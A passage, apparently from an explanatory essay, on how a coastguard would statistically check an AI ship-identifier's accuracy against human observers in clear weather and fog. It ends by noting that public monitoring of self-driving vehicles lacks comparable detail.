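After that, the coastguard has to keep checking accuracy in each condition, which is slow for rare conditions if it picks ships at random. Suppose it establishes the right answer for 100 randomly chosen ships a month, of which 60 are in clear weather and 10 in fog. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% for the AI in clear weather requires about 150 ships, or two and a half months of checks. Detecting a fall from 74% to 69% for the observers in fog requires about 490 ships, or four years of checks. The coastguard should therefore check a much larger share of the ships in fog than of the others.

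The AI should also keep labelling ships in fog in the background, while the observers make the decisions. Otherwise the coastguard wouldn't notice if an update made the AI better than the observers in fog. A similar change happened between 2017 and 2025, when vision models overtook people on distorted pictures.

Public monitoring of self-driving vehicles hasn't reached this level of detail. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage by month, location and whether a person was supervising, but those reports still wouldn't show how many of the miles were driven in fog.
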